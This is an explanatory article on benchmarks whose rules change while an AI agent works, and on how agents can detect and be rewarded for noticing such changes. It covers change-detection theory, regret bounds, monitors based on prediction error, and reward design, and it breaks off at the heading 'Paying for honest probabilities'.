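# Non-stationary evaluation environments: benchmarks that change, and rewards for noticing that a model of the world has failed

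## What it means for a test environment to change

A non-stationary evaluation environment is a test in which the rules, the evidence, the costs or the other participants change, often without warning, while an AI system is working on the task. Researchers use such tests to find out whether the system notices that its expectations no longer hold, and how it responds.

Most tests of AI are fixed. An exam-style benchmark has an answer key that doesn't change during the test. Newer benchmarks set a task, such as booking a room through a simulated travel site, and replace the key with a verifier, a program that decides whether the agent completed the task. Their environments are mostly static too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynaWeave* that the usual assumption is that only the agent changes the environment once the task begins. Their software adds outside events to existing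 tasks. In one example, an agent confirms that a hotel room is free, but another guest takes it before the agent's next step, so the agent's information, correct when it checked, is now out of date.

When a change alters what the user wants, the verifier must change too. Suppose a user asks for a meeting at 15:30 and then changes the time to 16:00. The original check would reject the right booking, and deleting it would allow any time, so Yang and colleagues update the expected time and leave the other checks alone. If a room becomes unavailable instead, the user still wants the same time, so the verifier still checks for it and only the plan has to change. Under their strictest validation, a new verifier must reject a solution to the old task and accept an adapted one.

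### Agents, environments and hidden state

The agent is whatever chooses the actions. The environment is everything it acts on and observes, including rules, tools, costs and other agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sets out the standard picture, in which the environment has a state that the agent never sees directly. Each action, together with chance, changes this hidden state, and the agent receives an observation that may be partial or noisy. The agent predicts what it will observe next, compares the prediction with the observation, and corrects its belief about that state.

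The expectations behind those predictions are the agent's world model. They may be written out as equations or implicit in a language model's behaviour. Surprise is the gap between what the world model predicted and what the agent observed. An environment is non-stationary when the results of the same action in the same visible situation change over time.

Suppose an AI agent orders stock for a shop. It sees the stock on the shelves, the daily sales and the date each delivery arrives. The supplier has always delivered about 10% of orders late, and the agent keeps just enough reserve stock to cover that, because running out loses sales and extra stock ties up cash. Then the supplier switches to a cheaper haulier, and 40% of deliveries start to arrive late. Nobody tells the agent. The true late rate is part of the hidden state, the 10% figure is part of the agent's world model, and each delivery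 date is an observation. One late delivery is only weak evidence of a change, because one order in ten was late before.

Some published benchmarks use environments much like this shop. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of running an online store, using 98,843 real product records, and delays suppliers' shipments at random. The agent can look up the current shipping time, but not the odds of a delay or when the supplier will recover. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordering agent an expected delivery time that can be wrong. The agent learns the real delay only as orders arrive, and some never arrive.

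### What can change, and how a change shows itself

Five kinds of change cover most of the designs in use.

| Kind of change | What becomes different | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | What follows from an action, or which actions are valid | Late deliveries rise from 10% to 40% |
| Evidence | The information that supports a belief | A recount shows that the stock records were wrong |
| Costs and tools | The price or availability of a means of acting | The supplier's ordering site goes down |
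| Goals | What the user wants | The owner stops selling fresh food |
| Other agents | How people or programs respond | A rival shop starts buying the same supplier's stock |

Researchers classify changes differently. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark with 26 changes across 352 tasks. It separates changes of rules, structure (where things are and how they relate), permissions, resources and tool paths, and has another class for mixtures. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sorts changes by what drives them as well as by what they affect. A passive change happens whatever the agent does, as when the haulier's trucks break down. An active change depends on the agent's own conduct, so the agent has to find a change that it caused. For example, a supplier might put the shop at the back of the queue because the agent keeps cancelling orders.

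How much of a change the agent sees matters as much as the change itself. Yang and colleagues call an event loud if the agent receives an explicit notice, partial if an observation reveals only some of it, and silent if the agent must discover it through its tools. The shop's supplier could write that four in ten orders will now be late (loud), mention only "transport difficulties" (partial), or send nothing (silent).

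*NS-Gym*, a toolkit by Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives the experimenter finer control over what the agent is told about a change. In one of its environments, an agent on a frozen lake moves in its intended direction with a certain probability, and the ice becomes more slippery partway through. The experimenter can tell the agent nothing, tell it only that some parameter has changed, tell it by how much, or give it an up-to-date model of the lake. This choice determines what the test can measure. An agent that copes well after being told everything about the change has shown that it can use new information, but not that it can detect a change on its own.

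### Why nobody can list every consequence

It is hard to avoid these problems by giving the agent a complete list of what could happen, and the obstacles have long been known. Bulitko and Koenig (2005), in *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2005 Workshop on Planning and Learning*, named two of them. Other agents and outside events alter the state of the world, so an agent cannot be certain what its own actions will do. People also react to what the agent does. If the shop doubles its orders, the supplier may raise its prices.

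Delayed feedback is a further obstacle. In the online store of Shi and colleagues, a new order takes cash out of the account immediately, but refunds and bad reviews appear only after delivery. By then the agent has made many more decisions, and it has to work out which of its earlier ones caused the bad result.

Like the agent, the designers don't know in advance every way the environment can differ from their model of it. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes an underwater robot whose software was developed in a simulator. Every change in the simulated sensor readings meant a real change in the surroundings, but in the sea many different readings can mean the same thing. A robot built on the simulator's assumption keeps reporting discrepancies between its sensors and its model, and can get stuck replanning, so that it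 freezes or drifts off course and loses contact with its operators. A list of hazards drawn up in the simulator would not have included this problem, because the simulator itself was at fault. Engineers had to add logic that grouped similar readings together before the robot could work in open water.

The shop's original 10% is a different sort of unknown. The agent does not know which order will be late, but it knows what lateness is and how often to expect it, so it can hold a sensible reserve. For a possibility that nobody has listed there are no odds to look up. Zettlemoyer, Pasula and Kaelbling, in the proceedings that Bulitko and Koenig edited, found a partial remedy while teaching a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. Their rule for picking up a block gives an 80% chance of success, a 10% chance that the block falls on the table and a 5% chance that nothing happens. The last 5% goes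 to a "noise outcome" with no description at all, which stands for every untidy way in which a tower can collapse. The general formula is

p(noise) = 1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the outcomes that somebody did list. An agent with such a rule has at least set aside some probability for what it cannot describe. It still needs a figure for how much to set aside, and past data can supply that only as long as the future resembles them.

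Doctor and colleagues, following a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, define novelty as anything that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. Novelty is therefore relative to the agent. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a supply-chain game, card R-07 triggers a fire at the supplier's plant that destroys its stock and halts production for three periods. The fire is a novelty to a player that assumed steady supply, but not to the designers, who wrote it into the game.

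### Five abilities that one score can blur

When the shop's supplier gets worse, the ordering agent has to do five things to respond well, and it can succeed at some but fail at others.

The agent has to detect that the 10% model has failed. It can have a long detection delay, or it can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. Baek and colleagues found that language models were good at spotting sudden shifts in demand that a standard stocking formula missed, but sometimes reported a shift where there was only noise.

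The agent has to revise its model, replacing 10% with a figure near 40%. Keplinger and colleagues' framework separates this step from detection. A monitor flags the change and a model updater works out the new dynamics, and an agent may have the monitor without the updater. The underwater robot was in roughly that position, as it registered discrepancies all day but drew no usable conclusion from them.

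The agent has to keep the failed prediction on record. If it overwrites 10% with 40%, it may place good orders from then on, but neither the agent nor the owner will be able to tell that the forecast was wrong, how long it was wrong, or which standing orders are still based on it.

It has to replan, for example by ordering earlier, holding more stock, or looking for another supplier. Jong and Stone, also writing in Bulitko and Koenig's 2005 volume, noticed that when a reliable action suddenly stops working, a learning agent may keep retrying it until time runs out, because it updates its model only between attempts at the task. They proposed running a statistical test of the model whenever the agent returned to the same state too often within one attempt, but they had not yet built the system.

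While an agent is unsure whether its environment has changed, it has to limit actions that are hard or impossible to undo. For example, three late trucks don't justify a two-year contract with a new supplier. An agent that knows about a possible change may still overreact. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), language models ran a four-stage supply chain and received a warning with stated uncertainty, so they didn't have to detect the possible change themselves. The chains run by three of the four models ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a benchmark policy that covered the expected shortage. For two of those three, the warning raised costs under every demand pattern tested.

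A single success rate does not show these differences. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, put five language models into a grid game in which hazards spread, movement becomes less reliable and the player sees only the nearby squares. On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 38% of games and GPT-5 mini 30%, but in the games they won, Gemini averaged 73 steps and a score of −22.3, against 42 steps and −2.2 for GPT-5 mini. Which model adapted better depends on how much weight wasted steps and collisions are given. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also read the action logs and found agents that kept to early guesses about the hidden rules and failed to adjust after a shift, which the success rate alone would not have revealed. The final bank balance in *MerchantBench* has the same limitation. The best AI configuration ended the year with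 27.3% of the net assets of human players who had no experience in online selling, but that figure cannot show whether the agents were slow to notice problems, drew the wrong lesson or tied up their cash.

### Is every change only a hidden variable?

A serious objection to the idea of a changing environment is that it can be described as a larger environment with fixed rules and a variable the agent doesn't see. For example, the shop's hidden state could include the condition of the supplier, which is either good or bad and has a small fixed chance each week of switching. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) states that any source of non-stationarity can be included in the unobserved state, which makes the problem stationary.

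Part of the confusion comes from two meanings of "stationary". In probability theory, a process is stationary if its statistics are the same no matter when one starts observing it. A supplier that has been switching between good and bad at constant odds for long enough meets that condition. Researchers who study learning from rewards call the same supplier non-stationary because it can be good one week and bad the next. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) points out this conflict in usage.

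The choice of hidden variable has practical effects too. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, give an example with two options. Option 1 pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. Option 2 has a hidden setting, redrawn at every step, that makes it pay 1 for certain or 0 for certain with equal chance. One can describe option 2 as a machine that changes constantly or as a fair coin that never changes, and no player could tell the two apart. Yet the description alters the grade. Dynamic regret compares an agent with one that always knows the current hidden setting. That all-knowing player takes option 2 when it pays 1 and option 1 otherwise, and so earns

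½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9

per step on average. The best that a real player can do is to take option 1 every time and earn 0.8. Dynamic regret therefore charges a perfect player 0.1 per step for failing to know the unknowable. Under the fair-coin description the charge vanishes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the definition of non-stationarity should rest on what an agent can experience, so that two environments no agent could distinguish always fall in the same class.

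The objection is right about designed tests in particular, because a fixed procedure, the generator, decides when changes come and what they are, and agents can learn it. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict streams of zeros and ones in which the proportion of ones jumped at unannounced moments. When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned to anticipate them perfectly and did as well as a predictor given the location of every jump. With two kinds of irregular jump, the best networks came close to the optimal predictor for each kind. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect familiarity with the generator. In the benchmark from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, the first change always falls between the fifth and the thirteenth task, so an agent trained on enough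 similar streams could learn to expect a change around then.

The objection leaves out changes that the generator does not contain. Genewein and colleagues also tested their networks on jumps that followed a different pattern from the training data, where optimal prediction was no longer guaranteed. On streams longer than those in training, the predictions grew worse but remained reasonably good. This was a mild departure, since the streams still consisted of zeros and ones and the change was still a jump in their proportion. The underwater robot met a larger departure. A larger fixed description of its situation no doubt exists, with a variable for every way that seawater can disturb a sensor, but neither the robot nor its engineers had it when the robot was launched. Similarly, the shop's agent may have learned from a thousand simulated suppliers exactly how often late rates jump, but a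 variable for lateness will not help it if the supplier starts delivering on time with half of each crate missing.

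## Theory: how fast a change can be detected and what adapting costs

Suppose the shop's agent knows that 10% of its supplier's deliveries are late now and that 40% would be late after a switch of hauliers, but doesn't know whether or when the switch will happen. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Its solution is a simple running score, and the mathematics behind it also gives a limit on how soon any agent can reliably notice the change.

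### The CUSUM detector

Each delivery is evidence for one late rate or the other. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is:

Z = ln [ P(observation after the change) / P(observation before the change) ]

A late delivery has probability 0.4 under the new regime and 0.1 under the old one, so it adds ln 4, or about 1.39. An on-time delivery has probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, so it subtracts about 0.41. While the supplier is still reliable, the average change per delivery is

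0.1 × 1.39 − 0.9 × 0.41 ≈ −0.23,

and after the switch it is

0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ +0.31.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) show in *Quickest Change Detection* that whenever the two regimes differ, the average of Z is negative before the change and positive after it. A running total of Z therefore drifts down until the change and then drifts up.

The plain total has a practical flaw. After 1,000 deliveries from a reliable supplier it stands near −226, and it would take more than 700 deliveries from the unreliable one to bring it back to zero. The statistician E. S. Page solved this in 1954 by measuring how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far. That is the same as resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

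Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), starting from W₀ = 0.

The agent raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Page's method is known as CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Because nobody knows when the change happened, the reset lets the detector compare every possible starting point and keep the one that fits the data best. W measures the strength of the evidence for that starting point.

Suppose h = 4.6 and the deliveries after the switch are late, on time, on time, late, late, on time, late, on time, late. W takes the values 1.39, 0.98, 0.58, 1.96, 3.35, 2.94, 4.33, 3.92 and 5.31, so the ninth delivery sets off the alarm. Four late deliveries in a row would also have set it off, and the probability that a reliable supplier is late for a given run of four is only 1 in 10,000. Four on-time deliveries would have erased the effect of a single late one on W.

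Walter Shewhart's control chart, an older method developed for factories, uses only the latest observation. In the shop, it would have to either raise an alarm at every late delivery, which means one false alarm in every ten orders, or never raise one.

### The shortest possible delay

Lowering the alarm threshold in CUSUM gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a shift too small to see on a plot. CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change with a threshold of 2, but raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

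Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out the main results on this trade-off. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that setting h = ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. The average delay after a real change is then roughly

delay ≈ h / I,

where I is the average gain per observation after the change, 0.31 in the shop. Lorden also proved that, as γ grows, no detector with the same guarantee can have a worst-case delay that is shorter by any fixed percentage. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a stronger result. If the threshold makes the average gap between false alarms exactly γ, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any detector, for every γ and not only for large ones.

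For the shop, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Guaranteed average gap between false alarms | Threshold h | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deliveries | 4.6 | 15 deliveries |
| 1,000 deliveries | 6.9 | 22 deliveries |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms delays detection by about seven more deliveries. The added delay is much longer for smaller changes. If the late rate rose only from 10% to 12%, the average gain per delivery would be about 0.002, and a detector designed for that change would take roughly 150 times as long to reach the same threshold.

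Lorden's worst case covers both the moment of the change and everything the agent saw before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves W at zero. If two deliveries happened to be late just before the change, W is already at 2.8 and the alarm comes sooner.

Lorden needed a worst case because no detector is fastest for every possible moment of change, and any detector can be made faster for one moment by making it slower for others. For example, a detector could toss a coin at the first delivery, then raise an alarm immediately on heads or run CUSUM with a threshold of ln 200, or 5.3, on tails. Its average gap between false alarms is still at least 100, since half the time the gap is 1 and half the time it is at least 200. If the supplier was unreliable from the first delivery, this detector takes about 9 deliveries on average to raise an alarm, against 15 for ordinary CUSUM, because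 half the time the coin triggers the alarm at the first delivery. If the change comes later, the detector takes about 17.

We can also picture the worst case as an adversary who picks the moment of change. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Moustakides showed that Lorden's measure corresponds to an adversary who has the same observations as the detector. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure in 1985, which corresponds to an adversary who knows how well the detector performs but can't see the data. A benchmark that times its changes based on the agent's latest observations resembles the first adversary, and one with a schedule fixed in advance is closer to the second. CUSUM is close to the best possible method against both when false alarms have to be rare.

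An agent that knows the odds of a change can detect it sooner. If the chance of a change at each step is ρ, and the agent limits the probability of a false alarm rather than the average time between false alarms, the evidence effectively grows by I + |ln(1 − ρ)| per step instead of I. With a 1% chance per delivery, this adds only 0.01 to the shop's 0.31. With a 50% chance it adds 0.69, so the passage of time contributes more evidence than the deliveries do. Knowing how a benchmark generates changes therefore helps most when changes are frequent and hard to detect.

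### When nobody knows the new regime

All of this depends on knowing what the supplier will be like after the change. Suppose the late rate rises to 20%, but the agent still uses the weights designed for 40%. The average change in its score per delivery is

0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ −0.05.

The number of late orders has doubled, but the score still tends to fall back to zero, so only a chance run of late orders will trigger an alarm. With these weights, the score tends to rise only when more than about 23% of orders are late. If the supplier instead starts delivering half-empty crates on time, every delivery lowers the score.

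Lorden's method tests many possible new regimes at once. For each possible moment of change, the detector finds the late rate that best fits the deliveries since then and uses it to calculate the score. For large γ, the delay of this generalised method is still approximately ln γ / I, whatever the new rate is. However, the method cannot be updated with a simple running formula, and its full form must keep every past observation. Later versions use only a recent window of observations. Another approach is to design the detector for the least noticeable change that still matters. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this can work better than the generalised method when false alarms need not be very rare.

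These methods still require someone to choose which kinds of change to test for. A detector that allows for any late rate from 0% to 100% covers the rise to 20%, but it would miss a change in the crates' contents that didn't affect the late rate.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Noticing a change is useful only if the agent then acts better, and a second branch of theory measures the actions directly. Over T steps, dynamic regret (the shortfall against an all-knowing agent) is the following sum, where μₜ is an action's average reward at step t:

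regret = Σ [ μₜ(best action at step t) − μₜ(chosen action) ]

No agent could keep this small if everything changed completely at every step, so theorists assume a limit on the total change. The variation budget B caps the sum of the largest changes in any action's average reward at each step. Suppose the shop can now choose between two suppliers and earns 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. If one supplier's on-time rate falls from 90% to 60% in one step while the other's stays the same, that adds 0.3 to the sum.

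Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, proved that in the worst case every agent has a regret of at least the order of B^(1/3) T^(2/3). They studied rewards that depend linearly on an action's features, and adapted a construction from earlier work on separate options. The construction goes like this:

1. Divide the T steps into blocks of H steps each, and start a new problem in every block, so that what the agent learned in the last one is of no use.
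2. Within a block, make the better action better by only about 1/√H. The reward is noisy, so the agent needs about H steps to tell the actions apart, and by then the block is over. It loses about H × 1/√H = √H per block.
3. There are T/H blocks, so the total loss is about T/√H. Shorter blocks are worse for the agent.
4. Each new block uses about 1/√H of the variation budget, or T/H^(3/2) in total. Keeping within B requires H to be at least about (T/B)^(2/3).
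5. With the shortest blocks allowed, the loss is T/√H = B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Ignoring constant factors, a million steps with B = 1 split into 100 blocks of 10,000, the actions differ by 0.01, and the agent loses about 0.01 per step. With B = 1,000, there are 10,000 blocks of 100 steps, the actions differ by 0.1, and the agent loses about 0.1 per step.

Dividing the bound by T gives a regret per step of (B/T)^(1/3). If B stays fixed while T grows, this goes to zero, so an agent that runs long enough does almost as well as one that knows everything. If B grows in proportion to T, as it does when the world keeps changing at a constant rate, the regret per step stays constant. At a rate of 0.001 per step, the worst-case loss stays near 0.1 per step however long the agent runs, because its experience goes out of date as fast as it gathers more.

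An agent can match this bound, up to logarithmic factors, by learning only from its most recent w observations. A longer window includes more outdated data, which adds about wB to the regret, while a shorter one makes the estimates noisier, which adds about T/√w. The best compromise is a window of about (T/B)^(2/3) observations, the same length as the blocks in the construction.

The agent has to know B to choose that window, and it rarely does. An earlier method by Besbes and colleagues, which restarts learning at regular intervals, also needs B. Wang (2022) points out in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* that a wrong value of B can make the regret grow in proportion to T. Cheung and colleagues removed the need to know B by having a second algorithm choose the window during learning, but this raised the regret to the order of B^(1/4) T^(3/4).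 In 2021, Wei and Luo eliminated this extra regret for several standard problems, still without needing B, and Wang extended their method to the smooth optimisation problems that Besbes and colleagues had studied. The method runs copies of a learning algorithm over short and long stretches of time. It restarts when a copy earns more than the current estimate of the best possible reward allows, or when the rewards fall well short of the estimates.

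### Changes that are invisible without probing

CUSUM receives a new observation at every step, whatever the agent does. But if the shop's agent has stopped ordering from its second supplier, it gets no new observations of that supplier. The second supplier could become excellent, and the first supplier's deliveries wouldn't reveal it. The agent can find out only by probing, which means sometimes ordering from the second supplier even though the first looks better.

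*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, October 2026) calculates how much reward an agent loses by probing when rewards have no noise. The usual option always gives a reward of ½, and each alternative gives slightly less, ½ − g. At an unannounced time, one alternative may improve to ½ + g. The agent knows all of this in advance except whether the improvement will come, when, and to which alternative. A single probe of the improved alternative reveals the change, so the agent has nothing to estimate and only has to keep probing the alternatives.

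Suppose there is one alternative, g is 0.1, the task lasts 10,000 steps, and the agent probes at random with a fixed probability. Zhang's analysis then gives these approximate losses.

| Share of steps spent probing | Cost if nothing ever changes | Average wait to discover an early improvement | Cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never discovered | Up to 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 steps | 100 |
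| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 steps | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 steps | 1 |

Probing about once every √T steps, here once every 100, balances the reward lost to probing against the reward lost to detecting a change late. Zhang proved that no schedule can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof relies on the fact that an agent that rarely probes behaves the same way in the stable world and the changed one until it next tries the improved option. Its delay in detecting the change therefore depends on the gaps between its probes, and it can shorten those gaps only by probing more in the stable world too. The same limits hold if the improvement is temporary.

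An agent therefore can't have almost no regret in a stable world and also be quick to find a hidden improvement. An agent that knows the variation budget, B, can do better. After trying each option once, it can permanently drop any option that is more than 2B below the best, because two options that each move by at most B can't close that gap. Without knowing the budget, an agent can never safely drop an option. Zhang showed that for any such agent, there is some world in which its regret is at least on the order of (T/A)^(1/4) times the rate achievable with the budget, where T is the length of the task and A is the number of options. Making the task 16 times longer doubles this lower bound.

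Zhang acknowledges that the conflict between exploring and saving effort is old, but the matching upper and lower bounds for this family of problems are new. It remains open how the trade-off works out when rewards are noisy and the agent knows neither the noise level nor the budget. The theory does show that an agent that stops probing, as some language-model agents do, can look perfect until an option it abandoned improves.

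### Monitors built on learned world models

CUSUM needs explicit probabilities for the old regime. A robot that has learned to walk by trial and error usually has none, but it may have a learned world model, and growing prediction errors would suggest a change.

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested such monitors on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). Hong trained each robot to move, then trained a neural network to predict its next state. Each test let the robot run normally for 300 steps, then added an error to its velocity readings. The error either grew by a fixed amount ε at every step or oscillated around zero with amplitude ε and a period of 100 steps. Hong tried 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of settings. Three kinds of detector monitored the network's prediction error. One flagged an unusually high recent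 average, one flagged unusual variability, and one flagged individual prediction errors that would have been rare before the drift.

When errors grew steadily, each robot had a fairly sharp threshold below which the detectors almost never flagged the drift and above which they almost always did. The threshold depended on the detector's settings and on the robot. On HalfCheetah it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 for detectors of the first kind.

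A better world model did not lower the threshold. Hong compared networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 units per layer. On HalfCheetah, the average prediction error fell from 0.254 with the smallest network to 0.145 with the largest, but the thresholds hardly changed. Hong attributes this to the main detector measuring errors relative to their normal spread, which shrinks as the errors do. Accuracy also did not predict which robots were easy to monitor. Hopper had the most accurate model of the four robots and the highest threshold.

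None of the detectors flagged the oscillating error, even at the largest value of ε. Hong calls this a fundamental limit of monitoring by prediction error and argues that the positive and negative deviations cancel out. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The prediction error is a squared distance at each step, so deviations in opposite directions don't cancel. The two conditions are also hard to compare, because ε is the growth per step for the steady error but the maximum size for the oscillating one. At ε = 0.01, the steady error reaches 7 by the end of a run, while the oscillating error never exceeds 0.01. Even the strongest oscillation, at 0.5, was only about as large as the accumulated error from a barely detectable steady drift on HalfCheetah. Hong also tried only one cycle length. The experiment does show that a monitor can completely miss one disturbance while detecting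 another that starts out far smaller.

The third finding, the most serious for anyone who relies on such monitors, is that the one-legged Hopper often fell before any detector reacted. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness". At ε = 0.05, Hopper fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is unstable to begin with and fell in about half of its runs even with almost no drift, but the drift made it fall sooner and in nearly every run. HalfCheetah and Ant, which are more stable, did not show the effect. Safety therefore depends on whether the detector reacts before the agent fails, and even the best possible detector can be too slow.

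Hong also tried CUSUM on the prediction errors, and it raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. A learned model's errors rise and fall as the robot moves through different situations, even when nothing is wrong, so Lorden's guarantee doesn't apply to them. A different threshold would have changed the figure, and the result doesn't rule out CUSUM for all learned monitors. But h = ln γ no longer guarantees anything once the model of normal behaviour is wrong. Hong's own detectors also raised false alarms on Walker2d, in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift.

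Surprise can also help an agent decide which sensors to ignore. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues tested this in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* with DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and uses it to train its behaviour. At each step the system predicts its internal state from the past alone, then calculates it again using the new sensor data. Surprise is the distance between the two results. When surprise is abnormally high, the agent looks for a combination of sensors that lowers it and ignores the rest. Training with randomly missing sensors prepares it for this. In simulated driving tasks where up to five sensors failed without warning, the agent earned more reward than versions without the mechanism.

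In all of these tests, at least one sensor still worked and the world followed its usual rules, so high surprise always meant a bad sensor. In a changing environment, it could also mean that the sensors are right and the world model is wrong. An agent that chooses the least surprising evidence will then discard the observations that could correct its model. The risk is greater in the single-sensor version, which ignores a badly corrupted observation and acts on its own prediction instead. In the shop, this would mean dismissing the late deliveries as clerical errors and continuing to assume a late rate of 10%. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs an independent check, such as a second sensor or a phone call to the supplier.

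### Using the theorems to design a benchmark

The detection results help a designer decide how long a test should run. If a shop benchmark requires false alarms to be at least 1,000 deliveries apart on average, even the best detector takes about 22 deliveries to notice the rise from 10% to 40%, so a test that ends ten deliveries after the change mostly measures luck. The designer can calculate I for each planned change, allow several times ln γ / I steps after it, and compare the agent's delay with that of CUSUM on the same data. The comparison is fair only if the agent has been told the possible regimes or has had a chance to learn them.

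Detection delay means little without the false-alarm rate, so some runs should contain no change. Otherwise an agent that always announces a change will get a perfect score. The theorems don't set the payoffs, so the designer has to decide how heavily to penalise a false alarm compared with a late one. Stable runs also show how much an agent probes for changes, and the designer shouldn't count all of that probing as error. Some changes should improve options the agent has given up, because a test in which only the current choice gets worse can't show whether the agent is still checking the others.

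The regret bounds are less useful for judging a particular agent. They describe the hardest problems that fit within a budget, where the differences between actions are just small enough to avoid detection. A real benchmark may be far easier, so an agent's regret can grow more slowly than B^(1/3) T^(2/3) on it without contradicting the theorem. The bounds also leave out constant factors, which can matter more than the exponents in a test of a few hundred steps.

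Low regret doesn't prove that an agent detected a change either. The agent with the sliding window achieves nearly the best possible regret rate without noticing any change, because it forgets old data on a fixed schedule. It couldn't tell the shop's owner that the supplier had got worse. A benchmark meant to measure detection has to test it separately, for example by having the agent report its current estimate of the late rate after each delivery.

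The theorems of Cheung and colleagues and of Zhang also assume that the environment's changes don't depend on what the agent does, which excludes a supplier that reacts to cancelled orders. And they assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. But Hopper can't make up for a fall by walking better afterwards, and the shop can't make up for signing a two-year contract with the wrong supplier.

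## Theory: how to reward an agent for admitting that its model has failed

Suppose the shop's usual supplier offers a binding contract. The contract earns the shop 10 if the supplier is still as reliable as the agent's old model predicts, and loses it 30 otherwise. Small orders, which the agent can stop at any time, earn 6 if the supplier is still that reliable and 0 if it isn't. The agent knows these payoffs but not whether the supplier has switched hauliers. To get the agent to notice the switch and admit it, a designer could use several kinds of reward, each of which creates different incentives.

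### Paying only for results

The simplest reward is the shop's profit, and on average it gives the right incentive. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the old model holds, the contract's expected profit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 and that of small orders is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. An agent that maximises expected profit will therefore place small orders, without a separate reward for doubting the model.

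But profit also rewards luck. A reckless agent that signs anyway earns 10 in four runs out of five, while a careful agent earns 6 in those runs. Over ten runs, the reckless agent still finishes ahead 38% of the time. It takes more than 90 runs for the careful agent's average lead to reach twice its standard error.

A reward based on profit also encourages detection only when detection changes a decision. If the supplier offers no contract and the agent places small orders whatever it believes, the agent earns the same whether or not it notices the change. Even if the owner is planning a second shop that relies on the same supplier, the agent loses nothing by failing to warn them. If checking the supplier costs money, the agent earns more by not checking.

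Many question-answering benchmarks have a worse version of this problem, because they don't penalise wrong answers at all. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that "I don't know" is never the best response when a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, because any guess with some chance of being right does better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

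### Paying for alarms

A designer can instead pay a bonus b for a true alarm and charge a penalty c for a false one. If the agent thinks a change has happened with probability r, an alarm is worth

r × b − (1 − r) × c,

and silence is worth 0. The agent should therefore raise the alarm when r is greater than c / (b + c). With a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so the agent should always raise the alarm.

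In the shop, each late delivery multiplies the odds of a change by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each on-time delivery multiplies them by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. If the agent starts with a 5% probability that the supplier has already switched, three late deliveries in a row raise it to 17%, then 46%, then 77%, and the third justifies an alarm.

Kalai and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to exam-style questions. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −L and no answer 0, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds L / (1 + L). They recommend stating the penalty in the question, since the threshold depends on it. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with stated rewards for abstaining equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. All four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Stating the threshold is of limited use when an agent overestimates its accuracy.

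The alarm formula also assumes that the agent must raise the alarm now or never raise it. When the agent is 77% sure of a change, an immediate alarm is worth 0.77 − 3 × 0.23 = 0.08. An agent that can wait without penalty until it is almost certain can expect about 0.77, because it collects the bonus if the change is real and avoids the penalty if it isn't. A fixed bonus therefore encourages late alarms. To reward speed, the designer has to reduce the bonus for each delivery between the change and the alarm.

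### Paying for honest probabilities

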